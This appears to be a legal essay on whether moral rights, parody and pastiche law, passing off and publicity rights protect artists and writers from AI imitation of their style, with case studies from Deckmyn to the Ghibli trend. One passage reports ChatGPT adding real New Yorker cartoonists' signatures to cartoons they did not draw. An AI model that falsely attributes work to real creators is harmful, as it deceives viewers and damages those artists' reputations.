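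Rai and the lead actor, Dhanush, were considering legal action in August 2025, according to Firstpost's *Raanjhanaa AI ending controversy* (2025), but no court seems to have ruled on the dispute. Rai has also argued for a consent clause in film contracts, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'*. Such a clause would probably protect an Indian director more than the statute does. AI changes little in the legal analysis, since Eros could have reshot the ending with a double, but it let Eros replace the climax of a twelve-year-old film without involving the director or the star.

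### Altered lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

The alterations in GEMA's earlier case, against OpenAI, were accidental. GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions about nine German songs, such as what the words were and who had written them. With online search switched off, it returned altered versions of the lyrics. In November 2025 the court, LG München I, found for GEMA on ordinary copyright grounds, holding that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters and that the answers reproduced them (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

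GEMA also wanted the court to stop the chatbot naming the lyricists as authors of the altered words. It lost on this point, for reasons that bear directly on style. In German law, the general right of personality can protect people who are falsely presented as the author of something they did not make. The leading case, from 1989, involved fake paintings bearing Emil Nolde's name. The judges in GEMA's case distinguished this from distortion of an author's own work, which harms the bond between author and work. The altered lyrics were still reworkings of what the lyricists had written, so the false-attribution rule did not apply.

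The judges did not decide the remaining question, whether a chatbot's mistakes distort a lyric, because GEMA already had an order against the outputs under its economic rights. A ruling would have been useful, since few AI cases offer such a clear example of a recognisable work altered and then presented under its author's name.

The distinction can be applied to the illustrator:

- If a system reworks one of her actual foxes, she may have an integrity claim.
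- If it draws a new fox and somebody presents it as hers, she may have a claim for false attribution.
- If it draws a new fox in her manner and nobody says that she drew it, she has neither.

The fur leaflet is in the last group, and so is the racist cartoon.

Another reason the court rejected the personality claim was that naming lyricists as authors concerns their professional life, where German law protects people only against grave effects such as stigmatisation or social exclusion. A few wrong words in a Christmas song fall far short of that, though a racist verse under the songwriter's name might be grave enough.

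The judgment is not final. An appeal to the higher regional court in Munich was still pending when the German music site laut.de reported the Suno ruling in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

### Parody and the discriminatory message

One rule in European copyright law seems to fit the racist cartoon closely. In January 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a member of the far-right Flemish party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars at a New Year reception in Ghent. The cover reworked a 1961 album cover from *Suske en Wiske*, Willy Vandersteen's comic series. The original shows a figure in a white tunic scattering coins to a crowd. On the calendar the figure was the mayor of Ghent, and the people gathering the coins wore veils or had dark skin. Vandersteen's heirs and others sued, and the Belgian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what counts as a parody.

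In *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014) the Court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. It does not need to mock the work it borrows from, so Deckmyn's calendar could use a comic book to attack a mayor. But the Belgian court also had to strike a fair balance between the copyright owners' interests and the parodist's freedom of expression, and to decide whether the calendar conveyed a discriminatory message. If it did, the owners had in principle a legitimate interest in not having the work associated with that message.

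In Deckmyn v Vandersteen, the court recognised that a message can harm the people behind a work even when everybody knows that they did not write it. Deckmyn's cover was a new drawing, not a defaced copy of the album, and an AI system could produce one like it in seconds. It counted as a use of Vandersteen's work because it took enough from the original cover.

The rule is narrow. The interest belongs to whoever holds the copyright, which may be a publisher, and courts weigh it only when somebody relies on the parody exception. The Court also tied it to discrimination, which EU law already prohibits, so it isn't a general right to keep one's work away from disagreeable causes. It probably wouldn't have arisen if the fur traders had parodied a real page of the illustrator's book. In *Grenzen freier Benutzung von urheberrechtsgeschützten Fotos* (2016), Germany's highest civil court, the BGH,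 later applied the European approach to a photograph of an actress that a reader of a Berlin newspaper had edited to make her look fat.

### Pastiche after Pelham II

A parody has to be humorous, and most imitations of a style aren't. The same European exception also covers pastiche, but hardly anybody had litigated that term until a dispute over a music sample. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham looped two seconds of drumming from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" under the song "Nur mir". Kraftwerk's founders sued, and the case has gone on for more than twenty years. Germany introduced an exception for pastiche in June 2021, and its Federal Court of Justice asked the European court what the word means.

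The Grand Chamber defined pastiche on 14 April 2026 in case C-590/23, known as Pelham II. Under the operative text, which the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reprints in *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026), a pastiche must evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them. It must also use some of their characteristic, copyright-protected elements to engage with those works in an artistic or creative dialogue that people can recognise as one. The dialogue may be a tribute, a joke, a criticism or "an overt stylistic imitation of those works".

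The pastiche exception does not cover hidden imitation or plagiarism (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’*, 2026). No one has to prove what the maker intended, as long as a person who knows the earlier work would recognise the pastiche. The German court now has to apply this to Pelham's song "Nur mir". Its earlier remarks were fairly favourable to him, since it had noted that the song engages artistically with the rhythm in a different genre.

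The judgment is a mixed result for anyone hoping that European law would restrain style imitation. Openness about the borrowing counts in the imitator's favour. If an AI picture borrows the illustrator's fox and scarf, a caption reading "in the style of" followed by her name makes the borrowing easier to recognise and so, if anything, easier to defend, though it also ties her more closely to the message. The test also ignores purpose, so a court need not ask whether the fur traders meant to use her style against her. *All you need is dialogue*, a commentary from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, contrasts this with the Court's earlier test for quotation, under which the use had to serve the purpose of dialogue.

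The Court held nothing specific about style alone. As Eleonora Rosati points out in The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), it observed only that the exception applies to protected elements. A picture that takes no protected elements needs no exception. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had gone further, warning that stylistic features are not always free to use, because closely imitating the style of *a single work* may borrow a combination of features that is original in itself. This could matter for AI tools that let a user upload one picture as a style reference, but it gives an artist little help against a system that was trained on two hundred of her pictures and copies none of them in particular.

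Pelham II also casts doubt on part of LG München I's reasoning in the OpenAI case. The court rejected a pastiche defence partly because a model has no personality to express through the borrowed elements, but under the European test the maker's state of mind doesn't matter. The result would probably be the same, because a lyric with a few words wrong doesn't seem to be in recognisable dialogue with the song.

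Together, Deckmyn and Pelham II have an odd consequence. Someone who copies a little of a real page for a racist cartoon must rely on an exception, and a court will then weigh the artist's interest in not being associated with its message. A more skilled imitator who makes the same kind of cartoon in the artist's style, without copying any page, needs no exception, so no court weighs that interest, even though this cartoon may hurt the artist more.

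### The case for protecting style, and the reply

Some lawyers think this gap has become indefensible. Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, a post for a Northwestern University law journal, argues that AI has upset the bargain by which copyright protects expression but not ideas. When a user types an idea and a system supplies the expression, the protected part takes almost no effort to produce, while what the artist spent years developing is free for others to take. Yi also mentions reputation, since people will connect a picture with the artist even if its subject conflicts with her values and her name appears nowhere.

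Yi offers two legal models. One is the American statute protecting architecture, which leaves arches, columns and whole schools such as art deco free for anyone to use, but protects a building's overall form and the arrangement of its elements. By analogy, Van Gogh could not own swirling brushstrokes or vivid colour, but might own his combination of them.

The analogy with architecture does not justify protecting a style. The law protects an architect's design for a particular building, but another architect may combine the same kinds of elements in a different one. Painters already have comparable protection, since copyright covers the arrangement within a picture. Van Gogh's combination of elements recurs across hundreds of canvases, and protecting it everywhere would be closer to giving an architect rights over every future building in her style.

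Yi's other model is the right of publicity, which American states use to stop people from exploiting someone else's identity. In 1988 a federal appeals court found for Bette Midler after Ford had hired a singer to imitate her voice in an advertisement. Four years later the same court let Vanna White, a game-show host, sue over a robot in a wig and gown standing beside a letter board. Yi reasons that if a robot can evoke White's identity, a recognisable style can evoke an artist's. This fits the illustrator's complaint better than copyright does, because she objects to the use of her identity rather than the copying of particular pages. But unlike Midler's voice, which came from her own body, an illustrator's style comes partly from her teachers and the books she read as a child, and other people are entitled to learn from them too.

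Westkamp proposes a new artistic personality right that would apply only to AI. He observes that creators' "hurt feelings" concern things copyright never covered, including a system's ability to emulate a distinctive artistic manner. The new right would let creators forbid such uses or demand payment for them. He derives it from freedom of art, which he reads as a freedom to refuse as well as to create. He also wants to keep the generous European treatment of pastiche for people but deny it to machines, partly because he expects AI companies to argue that their systems have artistic freedom themselves.

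If the right applied only to AI, human artists could go on learning from each other as before, which answers one serious objection. But the line would be hard to draw, because most artists' software now contains some AI. Westkamp's article covers only fully automated output, not the more typical case of a person using AI as a tool. The right would also cover "any imaginable use", so the illustrator could forbid the forest scene as easily as the racist cartoon. That makes it a general veto over machine imitation, much broader than the right of integrity, which covers only harmful treatment.

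The main objection to these proposals is that they would give one person control over a style that many people share. In 1911 Picasso and Braque were painting pictures so alike that even specialists can struggle to tell them apart, and if one of them had held a right in that style, the other would have needed his permission to use it. A whole school of Belgian and Dutch cartoonists adopted the clear, even outlines of Hergé's *Tintin*. With Ghibli, it is unclear whose honour is at stake. Miyazaki is the famous name, but several directors and a large staff of animators created the look, and the studio is a company. The right would often go to whoever became famous first or could afford to sue.

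A lesser-known illustrator who happens to draw foxes with a wobbly line, and who might never have seen the famous books, would be the most exposed. Copyright handles coincidence by requiring proof of copying, but it is very difficult to prove or disprove that someone copied a habit of drawing. A platform that received a complaint would have an incentive to take her pictures down before investigating.

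This reply is strong against a right to own a style but weaker against a right to object to its distortion. A rule could cover only people who name an artist, or otherwise set out to evoke her, and then use her style against her. Everyone else could still use the style, so the lesser-known illustrator and the forest scene would both be safe. Somebody would still have to decide which messages count, and the New York judge in the Shostakovich case gave up on that question. The court in Deckmyn answered it for discriminatory messages, but no court has yet answered it for fur.

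## When does the law stop work being passed off as a living creator's?

Several areas of law deal with false association, and they come closer to restraining an imitation of the illustrator's style than the right of integrity does. Judges applying them can ask whether readers think she drew the fur leaflet without deciding whether selling fur is wrong. Some rules apply when people wrongly believe that she made a work, and others when they wrongly believe that she endorses a product. In much of the United States, she may have a claim simply because a company used her name or voice to sell something. A close imitation of her style may help her prove such a claim, but it does not give her one by itself.

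### A parody that looked too real

Alan Clark, a Conservative politician, published his diaries in 1993. They were still selling well in 1997, when the London *Evening Standard* began a weekly parody of them by the journalist Peter Bradshaw. The heading was "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", and later "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", with a photograph of Clark beside it. Below the heading, a short introduction gave Bradshaw's name in capitals and explained that he was imagining how Clark might have recorded events.

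O'Hanlon's *Law report* (1998) describes Clark's two claims. One was for false attribution, under section 84 of the 1988 British statute that also contains the right of integrity. The other was for passing off, a common-law wrong in which someone misrepresents their goods as another person's and so damages that person's goodwill with the public. Mr Justice Lightman had to decide whether a substantial number of readers would mistakenly believe, for more than a moment, that Clark was the author.

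Lightman ruled for Clark in January 1998. He thought the newspaper had "succeeded too well in making the articles look real", because the heading and photograph pointed to one author and the introduction to another. He also considered how much attention people pay to the introductory lines in an evening paper. According to The Independent, he held that the paper could not rely on the argument that more literate or careful readers would have noticed the truth. A digest of the judgment, *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, concludes that a parody of someone's writing style can amount to passing off even when it names its real author.

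A more prominent label would have changed the result. Lightman stressed that the *Standard* could go on publishing parodies as long as it made clear enough that Bradshaw had written them. The editor, Max Hastings, promised a special edition of the column under the headline "Not Alan Clark's Diary", with Clark's eyes blacked out in the photograph. Under the ruling, Bradshaw could keep imitating Clark's manner and give him opinions that the real Clark found repellent. The judge considered Clark's reputation only because readers might think Clark had written the column and think less of him for it.

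English courts later applied passing off to endorsement as well as authorship. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a claim against Talksport, a radio station that had sent advertisers a photograph of him altered to show him holding a radio instead of a mobile phone. The illustrator would have a similar claim if enough people thought she had agreed to the fur leaflet. For an artist who takes commissions, this may not be very hard to show, since anyone who believes she drew the leaflet will probably assume she did so willingly. A plain notice that she had no part in it would remove both the belief that she drew it and the belief that she agreed to it.

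### Forged signatures

A signature names an author much more directly than a newspaper heading does. In 1989, the German Federal Court of Justice ruled on two watercolours in the manner of the expressionist painter Emil Nolde that carried his forged signature. Nolde had died in 1956, and the foundation that looks after his legacy brought the case. The court found that copyright law did not help, because an author's right to recognition covers only works he really made. But it held that the general right of personality could still protect a famous painter more than thirty years after his death.

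The foundation could insist only on the removal of the false signature, and could not have the pictures destroyed. If the forger had left the front unsigned and written "in the manner of Emil Nolde" on the back, he could have painted the same watercolours without committing this wrong.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has also been putting real artists' names on cartoons they did not draw. After the singer Dolly Parton died in August 2026, a cartoon of her entering heaven with the actor Tim Curry, who died that month, went viral. It was signed "BLOPER", the pen name Brendan Loper uses on his cartoons for *The New Yorker*, but Loper had not drawn it. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026), which draws on an investigation by Nieman Lab, reports that a fan of Parton's had asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook.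 Loper's twin brother asked him about it first, and then strangers did too.

Nieman Lab documented ChatGPT reproducing the signatures of more than 15 cartoonists. Some of the signatures appeared in the reporter's own tests, including those of George Booth and Saul Steinberg, who are dead. OpenAI declined to explain how its models had learned the signatures. After Nieman Lab contacted the company, ChatGPT began to show a warning when users asked for *New Yorker*-style cartoons, but it still put real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons.

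The fan had not named Loper and apparently did not want to deceive anyone, so the false attribution came entirely from the system. Passing off does not require an intention to deceive, and Loper could show that people were confused, although the case is an awkward fit for rules that courts developed for forgers and newspapers. In The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026), he calls his signature "the certificate of authenticity" and says he signs only work he wants people to recognise as his. A small "AI-generated" tag beside the signature might not be enough in England, because viewers would again see two conflicting messages about who made the picture.

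Trade mark law offers another route, with a fairly close precedent. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly because some of the generated pictures carried Getty's watermark. In November 2025 the English High Court found limited trade mark infringement in some of these outputs and gave no judgment on passing off, according to the law firm Wiggin. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson allowed Getty's trademark claims to go forward in the parallel American case in April 2026. A cartoonist who registered a signature as a trade mark could make a similar argument, as a reader of The Daily Cartoonist has suggested.

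None of these remedies would affect the drawing itself. If OpenAI reliably stopped ChatGPT from adding signatures, Loper would lose his best legal argument, and ChatGPT could still produce cartoons that look like his.

### Sound-alike singers

American courts went further in two cases about advertisements, although the imitators in both were human. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. After her agent turned it down, the agency got permission to use the song and hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, asking her to sound as much like Midler's recording as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture, but people who heard it thought Midler was singing.

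The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Midler in 1988. She had no copyright claim, because the agency had licensed the song and nobody can copyright a voice. But the judges held that advertisers who deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product take something that belongs to the singer. They did not hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful.

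Tom Waits's case is closer to the fur leaflet, because he objected to advertising itself. He had refused for years to make commercials and had publicly explained why. In 1988 the snack company Frito-Lay ran a radio advertisement for a new flavour of Doritos. Its agency had modelled the advertisement on Waits's "Step Right Up", a song that mocks salesmen's patter, and hired Stephen Carter, a Texan musician who could imitate Waits's rasping voice. Listeners who took the singer for Waits would think he had abandoned his principles for money.

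A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The compensation included $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings. The same appeals court upheld these sums in 1992. It also accepted his claim for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, but cancelled a separate $100,000 award because it compensated him twice for the same harm.

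Frito-Lay argued that the jury might have punished it for copying Waits's style, which anyone is free to do. The judges rejected this because the trial court had told the jurors to consider his voice, and had required an imitation so good that people who knew his voice believed they were hearing him. An advertisement that only reminded people of Waits did not meet this test.

A spoken notice that the singer was not Tom Waits would therefore probably have defeated his voice misappropriation claim, and would certainly have weakened his claim for false endorsement. The effect on Midler's claim is less certain. The court described the wrong as taking her identity, which a disclaimer does not undo, although the judges had no disclaimer to consider. The difference matters for AI imitation, where an honest label is easy to add. A label cures the wrong if the wrong is deception, but if it is using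 someone's identity to sell things, the label may even prove whose identity the seller meant to use.

### Names that sell an AI product

Some companies have used creators' names to sell the imitation itself. Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by Superhuman, launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a user who uploaded a text saw a message that Grammarly was finding experts to review it. Grammarly then displayed a line such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography of Angwin, an investigative journalist. Brief comments, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared under her name beside passages of the text. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and a button inserted sample text.

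Superhuman used the names of Angwin, Stephen King and hundreds of other people without asking them. Angwin found out from an article another journalist published on 9 March 2026, and she sued two days later on behalf of everyone in the same position. Superhuman withdrew the feature that week. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and accepted criticism that it had misrepresented the experts' voices. In a BBC report that BusinessGhana reposted, he said that the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin sued, and that her claims were "without merit". Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists only the filing.

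Angwin relies on the right of publicity. New York's version dates from 1903 and now requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade. It applies even if the public is not confused. California's common law has a similar rule.

This weakens Superhuman's main public defence. According to Literary Hub's *Grammarly pulled its weird AI feature impersonating writers without permission*, a spokeswoman said the tool did not "claim endorsement or direct participation" and only offered suggestions inspired by the experts' works. That would be a decent answer to claims like Clark's and Waits's, which depended on what the public believed, but it is a poor one under a statute based on consent. Superhuman may do better by arguing that people are normally free to name their influences. A writing manual can recommend cutting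 adverbs and credit Stephen King for the advice without his permission, and courts will be reluctant to make that unlawful.

Angwin also told the BBC that the edits under her name made sentences worse and more complex, and in her complaint she says that a user might blame her for a bad grade. This is quite close to an integrity complaint, since the tool attributed opinions about writing to her that she may not hold. But her legal claim depends on the use of her name. If Superhuman had offered the same edits as the work of an unnamed "investigative journalist", she would have had very little to sue over.

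Artists made a related argument in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit begun in 2023 by the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. Judge William Orrick dismissed their right-of-publicity claims that year, as Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reports. Their revised complaint replaced those claims with Lanham Act claims against Midjourney, another image generator. Midjourney had allegedly published a list of artists whose styles its system could reproduce, including the plaintiffs, and displayed users' pictures in a showcase. The artists argued that this made them appear to endorse the product.

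In August 2024 Orrick refused to dismiss the false-endorsement claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024). He did not find that anyone had been confused. The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* explains that he left for a later stage whether a reasonably careful consumer would read the list and showcase as an endorsement. That will be difficult to prove, because a menu of styles looks more like a description of what the system can do than a set of endorsements. A disclaimer of any connection between the artists and Midjourney would make it harder still.

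The artists also brought a claim about trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise where a product comes from. Of all the claims in the case, it comes closest to protecting a style. Orrick let it proceed too, partly because Midjourney had used the artists' names alongside the look they described. A June 2025 ruling held that the comparison for trade dress needs only the system's outputs, and that the content of the training data has no bearing on false endorsement (Midpage, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The trade dress claim is therefore clearly separate from the copyright dispute over how the companies trained their models.

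Orrick has moved the key hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, mostly granting a request from Andersen's side, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). He could then rule without a trial or find that a jury has to decide. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have since filed a proposed class action accusing the AI music company Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify them.

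### Why American artists cannot demand credit

The claims so far concern someone else's work that carries, or seems to carry, the creator's identity. In reverse passing off, somebody uses the creator's work without the creator's name. The US Supreme Court largely ruled out such claims in *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* (2003).

Fox made a television series from Dwight Eisenhower's memoirs of the Second World War and later let the series' copyright lapse. Dastar edited the footage and sold it on video under its own name, with no mention of Fox. Fox argued that this violated the Lanham Act by misdescribing the origin of the goods. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical product on sale, which was Dastar. Fox's reading would have let creators use trademark law to control works indefinitely after their copyright expired. As Bambauer and Woods point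 out, the Court also reasoned that Congress could have given film-makers a right to credit when it passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, but did not.

Suppose an image generator learns the illustrator's style from two hundred of her pictures, and a user sells the results as his own. After *Dastar*, she can hardly use the Lanham Act to make him credit her. She still has a claim if he sells the images as hers, because he is then misrepresenting where his own product comes from. The law therefore protects her from false attribution, but it also gives the people who benefit most from her style a good reason never to mention her.

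### Proposals for reform

Bambauer and Woods think trademark law remains the best hope for American creators. In their view, the Lanham Act still covers false attribution and false affiliation after *Dastar*, and a small amendment would be politically easier than a new copyright entitlement. They also advise reformers to argue from economic incentives rather than creators' natural rights. Their evidence includes some musicians' willingness to give up part of their economic rights in return for guaranteed credit.

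Their test case is "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released in April 2023 with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew more than 11 million views before the singers' record company had it removed. A trademark claim would be plausible while listeners thought the two stars were singing. The claim would be much weaker once everybody knew they weren't, though the stars might dislike the song just as much. Like *Clark*, the trademark approach gives no protection against an openly labelled distortion.

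The NO FAKES bill would give people control over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance even when no one is deceived, with exceptions for uses such as news reporting, satire and parody. A bipartisan group of senators released a draft in October 2023, which expressly ruled out disclaimers as a defence. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in both houses of Congress in April 2025. The bill will lapse with the present Congress in early January 2027 if it has not become law by then. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, a separate 2023 bill that would have required labels on deceptive imitations, lapsed with the previous Congress.

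NO FAKES would help Midler and Waits, but not the illustrator, because a drawing style is neither a voice nor a face. The U.S. Copyright Office made the same distinction in 2024. It took artists' complaints about imitation seriously but thought existing law already offered some help, such as copyright when an output copies a particular work and the Lanham Act when buyers are likely to be confused about who made it. That answer is reasonable for the forest scene, which arguably needs no remedy, but it does not address the racist cartoon, which can harm the illustrator without copying a page of her book or confusing anyone.

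In September 2023, Dana Rao, general counsel of Adobe, which makes Photoshop and its own image generator, called on Congress to create a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right that would cover style. Artists could sue people who deliberately used AI tools to impersonate their work or likeness for commercial purposes. People whose pictures resembled an artist's by accident, or who had never seen the artist's work, would not be liable. The law would set damages in advance so that artists would not have to prove their financial losses.

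Requiring intent answers one of the main objections to owning a style, since the lesser-known illustrator with the wobbly line would be safe from liability. It also suits Adobe, because the user who typed the request would be liable and the company that built the tool mostly would not. The limit to commercial use is harder to defend. A stationery company that sold harmless forest scenes in the illustrator's style could be liable, while someone who posted the racist cartoon without making money from it would not be.

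| Proposal | What would make an imitation unlawful | Fur leaflet in the illustrator's style | Racist cartoon, posted free of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark law, as Bambauer and Woods advise | Confusion about who made or approved it | Only if readers think she drew or approved it | Unlikely, since nobody is selling anything |
| NO FAKES bill | A realistic replica of a voice or face without consent | Not covered | Not covered |
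| Copyright Office's 2024 recommendation | A digital replica of a voice or appearance without consent | Not covered | Not covered |
| Adobe's anti-impersonation right | Deliberate, commercial imitation with AI | Probably covered | Not covered |

Official proposals in Europe have also concentrated on voices and faces. The British government's consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024, asked about digital replicas of this kind. In June 2025 the Danish government proposed letting people object to realistic digital imitations of their body and voice, and letting performers object to imitations of their performances. For drawing and writing, the nearest European proposal is Westkamp's artistic personality right, which would apply to any machine imitation, harmful or not.

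The European Union's AI Act instead requires people who use AI to make a deepfake, meaning realistic content that viewers could mistake for the real thing, to disclose that it is artificial. It is doubtful whether a cartoon in a living artist's style counts as a deepfake. Even if it does, disclosing that AI produced the fur leaflet wouldn't tell readers whether the illustrator agreed to it, because she could have licensed a model trained on her own drawings.

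## What do artists and writers object to when AI imitates them?

Most of the legal rules against false association deal with deception, which is only one of the things artists and writers complain about when AI imitates them. Their complaints fall into four kinds, though one artist often makes several at once:

- **Lost income.** Customers take an imitation or a cheap substitute where they would once have paid the artist.
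- **Lack of consent.** A company trains its system on her work, or lets people use her name in requests, without asking her.
- **False association.** People think she made or approved something that she didn't.
- **Degradation.** The imitation cheapens what her work stands for, or turns it against her.

An integrity principle addresses degradation, while false association falls mainly under the right of attribution. The principle does little about income or consent. An illustrator may lose commissions to AI forest scenes made in her style without her consent, even if the scenes do not misrepresent her. An AI provider that adopted only this principle would therefore leave much of what artists object to unaddressed.

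### The Ghibli pictures of March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator that was unusually good at copying visual styles. 404 Media reported that users immediately filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait, and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi also took part. The tool refused requests for the style of a living artist, but OpenAI allowed "broader studio styles", according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station Star 99.7.

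On 27 March, the White House posted a cartoon on X of a stern officer handcuffing a sobbing woman, in the style popular that week. Its account had already posted photographs of Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, handcuffed and weeping, after immigration officers arrested her in Philadelphia. NDTV reports that the United States had deported her after a conviction for fentanyl trafficking and that she had allegedly tried to return. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) describes the cartoon as part of a run of mocking posts about deportation. The Verge judged it almost certainly AI-generated, though the White House named no tool.

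The cartoon mocking Basora-Gonzalez would have been cruel in any style. If it also wronged Studio Ghibli, it did so because audiences know the studio for films that treat frightened and powerless people with sympathy. But it is doubtful that the cartoon distorted the style in the strict sense, since the staff who posted it were mocking a detainee and may not have thought about Hayao Miyazaki.

The illustrator Karla Ortiz, one of the plaintiffs in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, objected to both the trend for Ghibli-style images and the White House's cartoon. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports her complaint that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products. "It's exploitation," she said. This objection concerns consent and money, so it applies even to an affectionate family portrait. She said of the White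 House cartoon that somebody had butchered Miyazaki's work to make something foul.

Other critics thought the number of pictures did the damage. In the Goethe-Institut's *Studio Ghibli style and the draining of meaning*, the writer Erik Hoel puts a crowd scene that took a Ghibli artist 15 months beside a version he prompted in 30 seconds. He concedes that his version lacks the original's complexity and personality, but he worries that the style loses its meaning once anybody can apply it to anything. An integrity principle can't do much about this kind of degradation, because no single picture causes it and refusing any one request would not prevent it.

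Haidar and Jiva (2025), in *AI Doesn't Paint*, call the harm a moral injury and think moral rights describe it better than arguments about lost earnings do. They point out that ChatGPT gave everybody much the same face, whereas Ghibli's animators drew Haru in *The Cat Returns* with sharp, angled expressions and Chihiro in *Spirited Away* with a softer nose and rounded eyes. They also report the criticism that cheerful AI pictures obscure the post-war pacifism in Miyazaki's films. Most of their objections, though, are about the lack of human intention and effort. A provider that accepted those objections would have to refuse every AI imitation, including a respectful forest scene as well as a racist cartoon.

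In *An insult to life itself*, Benton, Choi and Luo (2025) found 514.3% more negative than positive social media posts about the trend, or roughly six to one. That figure doesn't measure what artists thought, and it may overstate the public's dislike, since people who enjoyed the trend could post a picture instead of commenting.

### What Miyazaki and the studio have said

The title of that study quotes a remark by Miyazaki that critics repeated constantly in March 2025. He made it in a 2016 documentary, after engineers showed him a computer animation in which AI determined how a body moved. According to The Star's *AI coming for anime but Ghibli's Miyazaki irreplaceable, son says* (2025), the body was a zombie-like creature, and he called the animation "extremely unpleasant". It reminded him of a friend with a disability, and he said that whoever made such things had no idea what pain was.

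Miyazaki was reacting to grotesque movement, not to an imitation of his own drawing. Critics still had some reason to quote him, because later in the scene the engineers said they hoped to build a machine that could draw pictures as people do, and he remarked that humans were losing faith in themselves.

Miyazaki doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the 2025 pictures. Song (2025) reports in *Studio Ghibli stays silent on AI-generated art controversy* that the studio declined to comment on 28 March, and again when The Korea Herald asked about possible legal action. A cease-and-desist letter in the studio's name went viral, but fact-checkers at Alt News found it was fake, and the studio told the Japanese broadcaster NHK that it had sent no warning.

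Two of Studio Ghibli's leading figures commented on the AI Ghibli filter trend in 2026, and neither sounded very upset. Miyazaki's son Goro, a director there, told Bloomberg, "We didn't think much of it, to be honest." He thought it would become a problem if somebody made a lot of money from the pictures. GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend* reports the interview, but its headline is misleading because "not feeling negative" referred to AI technology itself rather than the trend.

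In September Studio Ghibli's chairman, Toshio Suzuki, told the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that he had turned down interviews in 2025 because he expected people to get bored. According to Zotomayor's *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend* (2026), Suzuki finds the imitations uninteresting and thinks anyone with a little knowledge can see through them. He also said that Miyazaki doesn't know what generative AI is, though a Chinese account of the same interview, 3DM's *吉卜力董事长谈AI图像热潮* (2026), says only that Miyazaki may not know.

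The reported remarks of both men concern the trend in general, so we can't tell from them what the studio thought of the weeping woman. Guessing is risky. In March 2025 most people would have named Ghibli as the victim of AI imitation, and many were sure they knew what Miyazaki felt. A nine-year-old remark about a zombie is weak evidence for a policy that tries to respect a creator's wishes.

### Sarah Andersen's "shadow self"

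The cartoonist Sarah Andersen faced hostile imitation years before AI could copy her. In 2011 she began drawing *Sarah's Scribbles*, a simple, semi-autobiographical comic about missed alarms and awkward moments. In late 2016 users of /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan, began rewriting her strips to promote genocide and Holocaust denial, adding swastikas and people being pushed into ovens. *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (Andersen, 2022), an essay for The New York Times, reproduces one strip in which the harassers changed only the words.

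Some readers believed the strips were hers. She received outraged messages and late-night calls, had to change her phone number, and asked her publisher to help clarify her position. Someone also turned her handwriting into a font, which she found "particularly violating". For years afterwards she wrote differently, trying to anticipate how people might twist each drawing.

The edited strips are a clear case for the right of integrity, because the harassers altered particular works. They also involved false attribution, since readers who thought the strips were genuine took her for a neo-Nazi. The font is harder to classify because it contains none of her comics, but it let anyone write new words in her handwriting, so it worked much like an AI system that imitates style.

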